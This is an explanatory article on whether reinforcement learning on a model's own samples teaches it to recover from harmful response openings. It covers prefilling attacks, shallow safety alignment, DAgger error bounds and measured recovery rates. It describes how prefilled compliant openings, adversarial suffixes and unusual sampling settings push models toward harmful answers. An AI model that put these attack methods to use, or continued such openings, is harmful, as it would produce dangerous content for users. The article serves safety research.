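# Whether on-policy reinforcement learning teaches language models to recover from harmful openings

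## What a harmful opening is, and how DAgger trains a learner on its own mistakes

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. A harmful opening, which many papers call a harmful prefix, is the first part of a response, or of the reasoning before it, that begins to comply with such a request. Recovery means turning to a safe answer after a harmful opening. A model that refuses well can still recover poorly, and it is an open question how much reinforcement learning on the model's own samples improves recovery. In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by copying an expert, an algorithm named DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) corrects a similar problem by training the learner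 in the situations its own mistakes lead to.

### One request, two openings

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for detailed instructions on breaking into someone's house. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, refuses, starting its response with "I cannot fulfill your request". If the same model gets the same request but has to continue a response that already begins "Sure, here's a detailed guide", it is much more likely to comply, because in ordinary text a guide tends to follow the announcement of one.

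Prefilling means fixing the first tokens of the response, or of the reasoning, so that the model must continue from them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do it, and in 2024 Anthropic offered it to Claude users as a way to steer the output. To measure its effect, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI. They then gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first few tokens of each answer, let it continue, and used GPT-4 to judge the result. The share of harmful outputs rose from roughly zero with no prefilling to 42.1% after five prefilled tokens, then more slowly to 51.5% after ten, 56.1% after twenty and 57.0% after forty. The recovery rate, which is the share of continuations from harmful openings that end in a safe answer, was therefore about 58% after five tokens and 43% after forty.

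Harmful openings also occur without prefilling. Some attackers search for a string of characters that, when added to the end of a prompt, makes the model likely to begin by agreeing. Others sample many responses at unusual settings until one doesn't start with a refusal.

In a 2025 ICLR paper, Qi and colleagues traced the weakness to where in an answer safety training had changed the model. They ran a chat model and its base model over the same harmful answers and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' next-token predictions at each position. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are the same and increases as they differ more. The divergence between the models was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

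The first few tokens of a response can by themselves greatly reduce harmful outputs. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 96.1% of the HEx-PHI instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The Llama-2 base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful outputs 68.6% of the time. Prefilling its responses with "I cannot fulfill" reduced that rate to 5.4%, and "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced it to 2.1%. A model can therefore look safe in testing after learning little more than to begin with a refusal.

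Write x for the request and h for a harmful response with first token h₁. The probability of the whole response is the probability of h₁ given x, times the probability of the rest given x and h₁. If training drives the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1, the product is 0, and the model passes every test that starts from the prompt. But if the response already begins with h₁, the model is certain to continue with the rest of h. Qi and colleagues call this kind of alignment shallow. Llama-2-7B-Chat did better than this limiting case, still recovering 43% of the time after forty harmful tokens. The experiments covered only models of about seven billion parameters from the Llama-2 and Gemma families, which are now several generations old, so the percentages are historical.

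### Where refusals come from

Chat models usually learn to refuse in two stages, first by imitation and then by reinforcement.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to give each token of an example response a high probability, given the prompt and the example's earlier tokens. For an example w₁, w₂, …, w_T, the training loss is the sum over t of −log p(w_t | prompt, w₁, …, w_{t−1}). In use, the model instead conditions on its own earlier tokens, including bad ones, which SFT did not train it to do. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, a paper on summarization, translation and image captioning, and noted that it can make errors accumulate along the sequence. In safety data, the example response to a harmful request is a refusal from its first token, so the model learns to predict every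 later token only after the start of a refusal. Qi and colleagues point out that people do not naturally write responses that start to comply and then decline, so the model has no such examples to learn from.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on responses it writes itself. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT. Labelers wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. Labelers then ranked the models' outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output they would prefer. In the last stage, the language model samples a response, the reward model scores it, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm adjusts the language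 model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with fresh samples. Each sampled continuation is called a rollout. Training on samples from the current model is called on-policy, in contrast to training on text that people or an older model wrote.

A reward model only approximates human judgment, so a language model that optimizes hard against it can drift into text that scores well but reads badly. The usual remedy is a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT model from which reinforcement learning started. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives the per-token reward for PPO as r − β·log(π_θ/π_ref), where π_θ and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to that token, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The more the trained model has raised a token's probability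 above the reference value, the more reward it loses by producing that token.

PPO also needs a value function, typically another network about as large as the language model, which estimates how much reward to expect from each point in a response. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does away with that network. For each prompt the model samples a group of responses, and the algorithm compares each response with the others in its group:

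Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Aᵢ is the advantage of response i, and in the basic version every token in the response gets the same advantage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO tends to use many more samples per prompt than PPO because a response's value is measured only against other responses to the same prompt. The DeepSeek team used 64 per prompt.

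Suppose sixteen responses to one harmful request each receive a reward of 1 if safe and 0 if harmful. If fifteen are safe, the mean reward is 0.9375 and the sample standard deviation is 0.25. Every token then has an advantage of +0.25 in the safe responses and −3.75 in the harmful one. If all sixteen are safe, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes only the KL term to the update.

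*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other institutions, discards such uniform groups, where the responses to a prompt are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch holds only mixed groups. It also drops the KL penalty and loosens PPO's cap on how far an update can raise a token's probability. Under the usual cap of 20%, a token with probability 0.01 gains little beyond 0.012, so rare behavior grows slowly. The full method raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30 points under plain GRPO to 50, and filtering prompts accounted for the last 8 of those points. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) still uses both algorithms as baselines for a new variant, in groups of sixteen. All of these experiments trained models on mathematics, where a checker can tell right answers from wrong ones and a model gets many problems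 wrong, but neither condition is guaranteed with refusals.

### How DAgger works

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) addresses a problem much like exposure bias. The researchers recorded a human expert steering a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart and trained a controller to copy the steering from the screen image. The track floats in space, so a kart that strays too far falls off. Training on more of the expert's laps did not help, because they were nearly all alike and showed little about how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., a controller trained the same way got stuck against obstacles. The expert there, a planning program, always jumped from a good distance away, so the data never showed Mario standing right next to an obstacle.

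DAgger changes which situations enter the data. In its simplest form it runs as follows.

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first learner to copy the recordings.
2. Let the learner do the task, and save every state it visits.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs of state and expert action to all the earlier data.
5. Retrain the learner on the whole collection and go back to step 2. After the last round, keep the version that does best in validation.

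The learner stays in control during step 2. The expert's answer goes into the training set, but the learner's own action decides where the kart goes next, so the data includes situations at the edge of the track. An optional setting lets the expert act part of the time in the early rounds, so that a poor first learner doesn't fill the data with situations that later learners won't reach. With one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after fifteen rounds. Mario learned to get unstuck because the later rounds contained many examples of being stuck.

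In a third experiment, which is closer to text, the learner read handwritten words letter by letter, with its guess at the previous letter as one of the inputs. Reading each letter separately gave 82% accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter always in place, as SFT does with words, gave 83.6%, and DAgger gave 85.5%. The gain is modest, but only a small part of the input came from the learner's earlier guesses, whereas most of a language model's input can come from its own output when the response is long.

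### The error bounds

Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost something between 0 and 1, so that T is the most that can go wrong. Let ε be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert's. Plain imitation measures ε on the states that the expert visits, and for it Ross and colleagues cite this bound:

learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

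The bound has one factor of T because the first mistake can come at any step, and another because the learner may then spend all the remaining steps in states unlike anything in its data. With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the bound on the extra cost is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is a mistake at every step. The bound is loose at these values. A learner that errs 1% of the time in familiar states and never recovers from its first mistake would be wrong on about 37 of the 100 steps on average. In a published example that Ross and colleagues quote, where a second mistake can cancel the first, the average is about 29. Both figures are far higher than the one mistake you might expect from a 1% error rate over 100 steps.

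DAgger's bound, for enough rounds of training, is:

learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + uTε + a constant that does not grow with T

Here ε is the error on the states that the learners visited during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof starts with the expert taking all T steps, then gives the learner the first step, then the first two, and so on until the learner takes all T. Each step given to the learner adds cost only if the learner's action differs from the expert's, which happens with probability ε, and then it adds at most u. Over T steps, the added cost is at most uTε.

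If a wrong action adds one unit of loss and the expert can recover immediately, u is 1, and the same figures give a bound of 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1. If the wrong action adds five units by the time the expert has recovered, the bound is 5. If the expert can't recover, u can be as large as T, and the bound is back at 100. The improvement from quadratic to linear growth in T therefore depends on a recoverability condition, under which the expert must be able to recover from the learner's mistakes in a few steps.

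Comparing 100 with 1 also slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because the two error rates are measured on different states. A 1% error rate may well be easier to achieve on the expert's orderly states than on the disorderly ones a learner gets into. Both bounds also count disagreements with the expert, whereas language models train on log loss. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) derives separate guarantees for log-loss versions of plain imitation and DAgger.

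### Visits and labels

For a language model, a learner state is the prompt plus the tokens the model itself has produced so far. The action is the next token, and appending it gives the next state. The learner is the model being trained. The expert can be a person or a better model, as long as it can tell what should come next from any state the learner reaches. For software agents, *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole turn, including its reasoning and tool call, as one action, and includes whatever the tools returned in the state.

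The recoverability condition also carries over. After "Sure, here's a detailed guide", a safe writer who took over could still decline with almost no harm done, so u is small. After a complete set of working instructions, declining would be too late to prevent the harm. DAgger's guarantee is also limited because it averages over the states the learner reaches by itself. An opening that an attacker prefills, and that the model would almost never write, has almost no weight in that average.

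DAgger trains a learner on states the learner itself reaches, and it supplies correct labels for those states. Some methods train on such states without supplying correct labels. Ranzato and colleagues discuss one called Data As Demonstrator, which mixes the model's own words into the training input but always takes the target from the reference text. If the reference reads "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", the next target is "walk" again, which is the wrong label for what the model has written. Ranzato and colleagues add that computing the right label is generally intractable in text generation, because it requires knowing the best next word after any string of errors. Finding an acceptable label is probably easier in safety training, because breaking off and declining is nearly always an acceptable way to continue a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues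 wrote training examples that follow this pattern.

Li and colleagues classify training methods by where the states come from and where the target actions come from. With Data As Demonstrator added, the comparison looks like this:

| Method | States in the training data | Target in each state |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The expert's | The expert's action |
| Data As Demonstrator | A mixture of the reference text and the model's own words | The reference word for that position, whatever came before it |
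| Reinforcement learning | The model's own | The model's own action, weighted by its advantage |
| DAgger | The model's own, mixed with the expert's in early rounds | The expert's action |

Like DAgger, reinforcement learning on the model's own samples trains on states the model itself reaches, but it uses a score for what the model wrote instead of a label for what it should have written. If the model refuses harmful requests from the first word in every rollout, it never visits a harmful opening, so there are no continuations of one to score. If a rollout opens harmfully and continues that way to the end, a low score makes that response less likely but doesn't supply the sentence that should have turned it around. That sentence enters the training data only if the model writes it in another rollout.

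## The case that sampling from the model already supplies the experience

Plain reinforcement learning starts every rollout from the prompt alone, so the model encounters a harmful opening only if it writes one. The case for relying on it is that models write many harmful openings when safety training begins. Sampling then puts the model into states that its own mistakes led to, as the second step of DAgger does. A reward at the end distinguishes good continuations from bad ones. The idea is older than safety training and comes from research on translation and summarization.

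### Sampling as a cure for exposure bias

When Ranzato and colleagues named exposure bias in 2015, they also proposed a fix called MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), which borrows from DAgger but does not use labels for individual words. The model writes its own sentence, and the sentence's score is a standard measure of its overlap with a human-written reference (ROUGE for summaries, BLEU for translations and captions). An older algorithm, REINFORCE, then raises the probability of the words in sentences that score better than expected and lowers it for words in the other sentences.

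The researchers could not get REINFORCE to converge by itself, because a model that starts from random weights and has a vocabulary of about 10,000 words almost never writes a sentence worth rewarding. MIXER therefore starts with supervised training. Next, it supplies the reference text for all but the last two or three words of each sentence and lets the model write those. The model then writes a few more words at each stage until it writes the whole sentence. Compared with supervised training, MIXER raised the score from 13.0 to 16.2 on summarization, from 17.7 to 20.7 on German-to-English translation and from 27.8 to 29.2 on image captioning.

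Some of that gain came from the reward rather than from the model's practice on its own words, because MIXER trains on the same metric used to test it. When Ranzato and colleagues tested summaries with BLEU, MIXER scored 9.3 if it had been rewarded for BLEU but 5.8 if it had been rewarded for ROUGE, below the 8.2 from supervised training.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, brought the labels back. In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher), usually on a fixed set of texts. Their method, generalized knowledge distillation, can let the student write the text and then compares the two models' next-token predictions at every position. For a prompt x and a student text y of L tokens, the loss is

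(1/L) · Σₙ D( p_teacher(· | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁) ‖ p_student(· | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁) )

where D is the KL divergence or a related measure. This is close to DAgger with the teacher as the expert. The label is a whole probability distribution instead of a single action, and each training step uses a fresh batch instead of adding to a growing dataset.

The teacher in these experiments was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and the students had between 77 million and 800 million. Training on the students' own text improved them 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on grade-school mathematics. In mathematics, training only on the student's own solutions beat every mixture with a fixed dataset. These results are good evidence for training on the learner's own states, but they relied on a teacher that labeled every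 token, which plain reinforcement learning doesn't have.

Agarwal and colleagues also combined distillation with a reward. The student maximizes (1 − α) times the reward minus α times its divergence from the teacher, where α sets the balance. For summaries, the reward measured whether the article supported the summary's claims. The resulting student wrote more factually consistent summaries than a teacher twelve times its size, so adding a reward can help a student surpass its teacher.

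### Recovery without special training

If language models already recovered from their own errors, neither DAgger nor reinforcement learning would add much. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether they do, using models trained to predict Wikipedia text. The researchers gave a model the beginning of an article, followed either by more of the real article or by text the model had written, and compared the quality of the continuations. If errors accumulate, the continuations of the model's own text should be worse, and the gap should widen as that text gets longer.

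The gap between continuations of real and model-written text was about 1% on automatic measures of quality, and it did not grow as the preceding text lengthened from 20 to 60 words. Human raters, scoring from 0 to 5, gave continuations of 60 real words 3.61 for quality and those of 60 model-written words 3.59. For consistency with the preceding text, the scores were 3.93 and 3.80. Even when the researchers shuffled the preceding words, the model soon returned to readable prose, and the effect of the shuffling shrank as it wrote more. He et al. called this self-recovery and suggested that the field had overestimated exposure bias. This is still disputed, and Agarwal et al. cite three papers that link exposure bias to poor text generation.

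The result offers limited reassurance about safety. The model studied by He and colleagues recovered in the sense that it went back to writing like Wikipedia. A harmful opening is usually fluent already, and its most natural continuation is the rest of the harmful answer. The tendency toward ordinary text that helps a model recover from a shuffled sentence therefore makes a refusal less likely here.

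Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, measured recovery from harmful openings directly. They collected unsafe reasoning that three open-weight models, which reason in writing before they answer, produced on adversarial prompts, and prefilled the first part of it. With 50 tokens prefilled, the models recovered between 7.5% and 17.9% of the time. Most of these models' samples did not recover, so training has to supply this behavior.

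### How many harmful openings a run contains

Zhang and colleagues also recorded how often the same models gave safe answers before their study's safety training began. StrongREJECT and HarmBench contain direct harmful requests, while WildJailbreak and Fortress contain adversarial prompts, which disguise the request or place it inside a story or puzzle.

| Model before safety training | Safe on StrongREJECT | Safe on HarmBench | Safe on WildJailbreak | Safe on Fortress | Recovery rate after 50 tokens |
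|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.1% | 23.4% | 48.1% | 49.6% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 30.1% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.2% | 63.3% | 56.0% | 48.9% | 7.5% |

The two small DeepSeek models learned to reason from the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and they complied with direct requests about half the time or more. A developer who starts safety training from such a model doesn't have to look for harmful openings, because the model's own samples will often contain them.

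These percentages describe finished answers. The share of harmful openings is probably somewhat higher, because a few harmful openings lead to safe answers. On WildJailbreak, the Qwen-based DeepSeek model gave harmful answers 51.9% of the time. If all of those answers began harmfully and 13.7% of harmful openings ended safely, then about 60% of its responses opened harmfully (51.9 divided by 0.863).

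Zhang and colleagues trained on 3,000 prompts with 16 rollouts each, which makes 48,000 rollouts per pass. Half of the prompts were benign, to keep the model from learning to refuse everything. If half the rollouts on the harmful prompts opened harmfully, the model would produce 12,000 harmful openings in one pass. Their full runs were longer, with six passes for plain reinforcement learning and three for their own method. Each training step used 64 prompts, so under the same assumption an early step would contain about 256 harmful openings. At a recovery rate of 13.7%, about 35 of those would end in a safe answer.

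The number of harmful openings depends heavily on the starting model and the choice of prompts. Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to only 4.8% of the StrongREJECT requests. At that rate, the 24,000 rollouts on harmful prompts would contain about 1,200 harmful openings and about 90 recoveries. If the prompts resembled those in HarmBench, the same model would produce about 9,500 harmful openings. These figures assume that the initial rate lasts for the whole pass, but successful training lowers it.

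### Prompts that keep drawing them out

A developer can slow that decline by changing the prompts. Qwen3-8B shows why this might work. It was nearly always safe on the direct requests in StrongREJECT but gave harmful answers to about half of the adversarial prompts in Fortress, so it had much more to learn from adversarial prompts than from direct requests.

The gap remained after plain reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues trained each model with DAPO on direct prompts alone, and the Qwen-based DeepSeek model then gave safe answers to 95.6% of StrongREJECT requests but only 70.5% of WildJailbreak prompts. A group of sixteen rollouts would therefore contain an average of 0.7 harmful answers for a StrongREJECT request and 4.7 for a WildJailbreak prompt. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 0.1 and 2.8. If training had switched to adversarial prompts at that stage, most groups would again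 have contained both safe and harmful answers, and GRPO and DAPO learn only from such groups.

Zhang and colleagues used the adversarial prompts only for testing, so their figures show that harmful openings are available to train on, but not how much recovery a model would learn from them. A model trained on a fixed set of adversarial prompts will presumably learn to refuse those too, so a developer would need new attacks to keep producing harmful openings. One possible source is an attack model such as Jailbreak-R1, which learned to write varied adversarial prompts through reinforcement learning. When Zhang and colleagues used it to rewrite the StrongREJECT requests, the Qwen-based DeepSeek model still gave harmful answers to 18.6% of the rewritten versions after plain reinforcement learning. Retraining the attack model as the target improves could in principle keep that share from falling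 to zero.

### How a recovered rollout trains the model

A score does nearly the same work as an expert's label when the model sometimes finds the right action by itself. Ranzato and colleagues give the gradient for both kinds of training. In supervised training, the gradient at one position, taken with respect to the scores from which the model computes its next-word probabilities, is

p − 1(target word)

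where p lists the model's probabilities for every word and 1(·) is a list of zeros with a single 1 at the given word. For REINFORCE it is

(r − r̄) · (p − 1(sampled word))

where r is the reward and r̄ is the reward the algorithm expected. The sampled word takes the place of the target, and the difference between the actual and the expected reward sets the size and direction of the update. When a rollout opens harmfully and still earns a high reward, the update amounts to supervised training on a recovery that the model wrote itself.

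Suppose the model samples sixteen responses to one harmful request under GRPO. Eight refuse from the first word, seven comply to the end, and one begins to comply but then stops and declines. Nine of the sixteen are safe, so the mean reward is 0.5625 and the standard deviation is 0.51. Each token in a safe response gets an advantage of +0.85, and each token in a harmful one gets −1.10. Training therefore makes the sentence where the one response changed course more likely. The harmful words before that sentence also get +0.85, but the seven harmful responses lower the probability of similar words with much more total weight.

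Responses that open harmfully and then recover would not be rare at first. If eight of the sixteen rollouts in a group open harmfully and each has a 13.7% chance of ending safely, the group has a 69% chance of containing at least one recovery. At Qwen3-8B's rate of 7.5%, that chance is 46%. In practice, recoveries will cluster on some prompts and be missing from others because some requests are much easier to recognize as harmful.

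The most direct evidence for this argument is that recovery rates rose when Zhang and colleagues trained models with plain reinforcement learning. With 50 tokens of unsafe reasoning prefilled, the rate rose from 13.7% to 31.3% for the Qwen-based DeepSeek model, from 17.9% to 52.8% for the Llama-based one and from 7.5% to 56.6% for Qwen3-8B. No rollout in that training started from a supplied harmful opening, so ordinary sampling was enough to produce the improvement. The results don't show whether the models learned from their own recovered rollouts or simply became more inclined to refuse at any point.

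The improvement also varied by model. With 500 tokens prefilled, Qwen3-8B's recovery rate rose from 6.6% before training to 43.4% after, while the Qwen-based DeepSeek model's rose only from 8.4% to 13.0%.

### Fewer bad states as the learner improves

A model that learns to refuse through plain reinforcement learning stops writing harmful openings, so it also stops gaining experience of recovering from them. DAgger has the same property. As the kart driver in Ross and colleagues' experiments improved, it spent less time at the edge of the track, so later laps added fewer examples of recovering from there. Agarwal and colleagues describe the same change in distillation as an advantage, because the student's text improves during training. DAgger's guarantee averages over the states the learner reaches, so having few examples of a bad state doesn't count against a learner that no longer reaches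 it.

DAgger, however, keeps its old examples. Pozzi, Incremona and colleagues (2025) adapted it to language models in *Mitigating exposure bias in large language model distillation*. Their dataset grows with each round, so the last round still includes examples from the first, clumsy ones. On-policy reinforcement learning instead discards its rollouts after one or a few updates, so a recovery that the model wrote early in training affects later training only through the weights it changed.

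On-policy distillation also discards its samples, and it still did better than training on fixed data in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, so keeping samples permanently is not always necessary. Keeping them might matter more for recovery, because a summarizer continues to write summaries throughout training, while a model that learns to refuse stops practicing recovery from harmful openings.

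### When the model's own samples are the wrong data

The case for sampling also assumes that a model learns best from what it writes itself. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* that this depends on the model. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. The pairs came from an existing dataset in one condition and from the model being trained in the other. The same preference model picked the better response in both. They then measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to reference responses, correcting for length.

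Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had extensive preference training, gained 9.5 percentage points from training on its own samples and 3.1 from the existing dataset. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that had only had supervised fine-tuning, gained more from the dataset (12.7 points) than from its own samples (5.6 points). Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, got slightly worse when trained on its own samples.

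Sun and colleagues explain the difference by dividing training into two stages. Early on, a model needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, and its own samples are not varied enough. Later it needs high-quality responses, and its own samples become the better source. Zephyr's results fit this account. After one round of training on the existing dataset, a second round on its own samples added 12.5 points, while a second round on the dataset added 3.0.

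These experiments concerned general helpfulness and used DPO, so they don't measure how well a model learns from reinforcement learning rollouts to refuse or recover. But a model that recovers from one harmful opening in thirteen, as Qwen3-8B did before training, may, like Zephyr, have too few good examples of its own to learn from quickly. Such a model may learn better by training first on recoveries that someone else wrote and sampling afterwards, much as MIXER began with supervised training because REINFORCE had nothing to reward.

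## The case that harmful openings vanish before recovery is learned

The opposing view is that training removes harmful openings before the model has learned to recover from them. The model can earn the reward by refusing from the first word or by recovering after a harmful opening. If refusing from the first word is easier to learn, harmful openings soon become rare and the model gets little practice at recovery. Its recovery rate then stays close to what it was when the openings disappeared.

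### How quickly the practice runs out

Two passes over the harmful half of Zhang and colleagues' training prompts produce 48,000 rollouts, in 3,000 groups of sixteen. The table shows what those rollouts would contain as harmful openings become rarer, assuming the model recovers from 5% of harmful openings.

| Rollouts that open harmfully | Harmful openings | Recoveries | Groups with both safe and harmful answers | Groups with both a recovery and a harmful answer |
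|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24,000 | 1,200 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 4,800 | 240 | 2,390 | 180 |
| 1% | 480 | 24 | 425 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 48 | 2 or 3 | 45 | 0.03 |

At a harmful-opening rate of 0.1%, about 1.6% of groups contain a harmful opening and 1.5% contain both safe and harmful answers. The last column matters most for recovery. If one rollout recovers and the other fifteen refuse from the first word, all sixteen earn the same reward, so GRPO does not reinforce the recovery. It does so only if another rollout in the same group ends harmfully, which happens about once in 88,000 groups at these rates.

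When a response opens harmfully and stays harmful, GRPO lowers the probability of its tokens, including those after the opening. The lost probability goes mainly to alternatives that were already likely. After a harmful opening, most of these continue the harmful answer in different words, so recovery gains little probability. *Learning from Hard Prompts* describes a similar imbalance in mathematics. When a model gets a problem right less than half the time, DAPO's filtering strengthens the push away from wrong answers more than the push toward right ones, and this imbalance grows without limit as right answers become rarer.

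The table uses the same rates for every prompt, but harmful openings probably cluster on certain prompts. If all 48 came from 1% of the prompts, where the model opened harmfully 10% of the time, they would fall in 30 groups, and about two of those groups would contain both a recovery and a harmful answer. That is far more than the 0.03 expected with equal rates, but it still gives the model very little to learn from.

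Some real training runs are smaller than 48,000 rollouts. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 harmful prompts with sixteen rollouts each, in a single pass. If 0.1% of those 16,000 rollouts opened harmfully and the model recovered from 5% of those openings, the run would contain about sixteen harmful openings and probably one recovery.

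### Groups without a contrast

If each response to a prompt is safe with probability p, a group of G responses contains both safe and harmful answers with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

This goes to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a theorem on how this removes GRPO's signal in safety training. When the model already refuses a prompt, the missing signal doesn't harm its behavior on that prompt, but the prompt no longer trains what the model would do after a harmful opening.

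The problem extends beyond GRPO. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient for a prompt is never larger than

6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3)

where L is the length of the response, γ measures how strongly the model's token scores react to changes in its weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's responses. If all the responses earn nearly the same reward, σ is close to zero and so is the gradient. The same holds for PPO at the start of each round of updates.

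Razin and colleagues mainly studied prompts on which a model does uniformly badly, but their theorem covers any input, including a prompt followed by a harmful opening. If almost every continuation of that opening is harmful, the model learns slowly there even when a developer makes it start from the opening. In their experiments with older models, a short round of supervised fine-tuning helped. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the inputs let later reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

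DAPO discards groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward, which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls silent groups. *DAPO* reports that in its original mathematics experiments, the share of prompts with only correct answers kept rising during training, so the algorithm had to discard more and more of them. If 1.5% of groups are mixed, filling a batch of 64 takes about 4,200 groups, or 68,000 rollouts, so a single training step would need more rollouts than the whole run in the table. The batch would contain about 64 harmful answers and almost certainly no group in which one rollout recovered and another did not.

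*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that sampling one prompt until it has produced both a success and a failure takes an expected 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 samples, where p is the chance of success. That is about 10 samples when p is 0.1 and about 1,000 when p is 0.999. Some developers avoid this open-ended sampling by choosing prompts in advance. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) samples 64 responses to each adversarial prompt and keeps only prompts that drew both harmful and harmless ones. A prompt with a harmful rate of 0.1% would draw 64 harmless responses about 94% of the time, and this method would then drop it.

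Filtering also can't produce a behavior that the model hardly ever shows. In *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), a study of visual Sudoku puzzles, a model trained with DAPO attempted each of the 1,024 hardest puzzles sixteen times. On 99.7% of the puzzles, all sixteen attempts were wrong and earned the same score. Similarly, if a model almost never recovers from a harmful opening, all its attempts after that opening will usually fail and earn the same score.

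### A two-step model of avoidance and recovery

A simple model shows how avoidance and recovery compete. It is an original illustration rather than a published result. Suppose that a response has two steps. In the first, the language model opens harmfully with probability a. If it does, it recovers in the second step with probability r. The answer is harmful only if the model opens harmfully and then fails to recover, so

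P(safe) = 1 − a(1 − r)

Give each probability its own logit, which is the unbounded number that a network computes before turning it into a probability. With u as the logit of a and v as the logit of r,

a = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and r = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

The derivative of a with respect to u is a(1 − a), and the derivative of r with respect to v is r(1 − r). The two gradients are therefore

∂P/∂u = −a(1 − a)(1 − r)

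∂P/∂v = a · r(1 − r)

Training lowers u, which makes harmful openings rarer, and raises v, which makes recovery more likely. Dividing the size of the second gradient by the size of the first gives

speed of recovery / speed of avoidance = r/(1 − a)

Both gradients contain the factor a, so the model learns avoidance and recovery more slowly as harmful openings disappear. The ratio of the gradients determines how much recovery it has learned by then. The recovery logit initially moves at a tenth of the speed of the avoidance logit if a starts at 0.5 and r at 0.05, and at the same speed if both start at 0.5.

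The ratio also fixes the whole path. Since da = a(1 − a)du and dr = r(1 − r)dv, it follows that

dr / (r²(1 − r)) = −da / (a(1 − a)²)

Integrating both sides shows that the following sum stays constant throughout training:

ln(r/(1 − r)) − 1/r + ln(a/(1 − a)) + 1/(1 − a)

With a = 0.5 and r = 0.05, the sum is −20.94. When a has fallen to 0.001, the two terms in a total −5.91, so the two terms in r must total −15.04 (allowing for rounding), which gives r ≈ 0.08. The model now writes a harmful opening once in a thousand responses, but it still fails to recover from 92% of those openings.

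The next table gives the recovery rate when a reaches 0.001, for several starting points. The three middle rows use the recovery rates that Zhang and colleagues measured in real models before safety training.

| Recovery rate at the start | Recovery rate at the end if a starts at 0.5 | Recovery rate at the end if a starts at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.075 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.137 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
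| 0.179 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.96 |

Whether plain reinforcement learning teaches recovery therefore depends on how often the starting model recovers, as well as on how often it opens harmfully. A model that recovers half the time becomes nearly perfect at recovery while it learns to avoid harmful openings, but one that recovers 5% of the time hardly improves. The measured rates lie between these two, where a small difference in the starting recovery rate leads to a large difference in the final rate.

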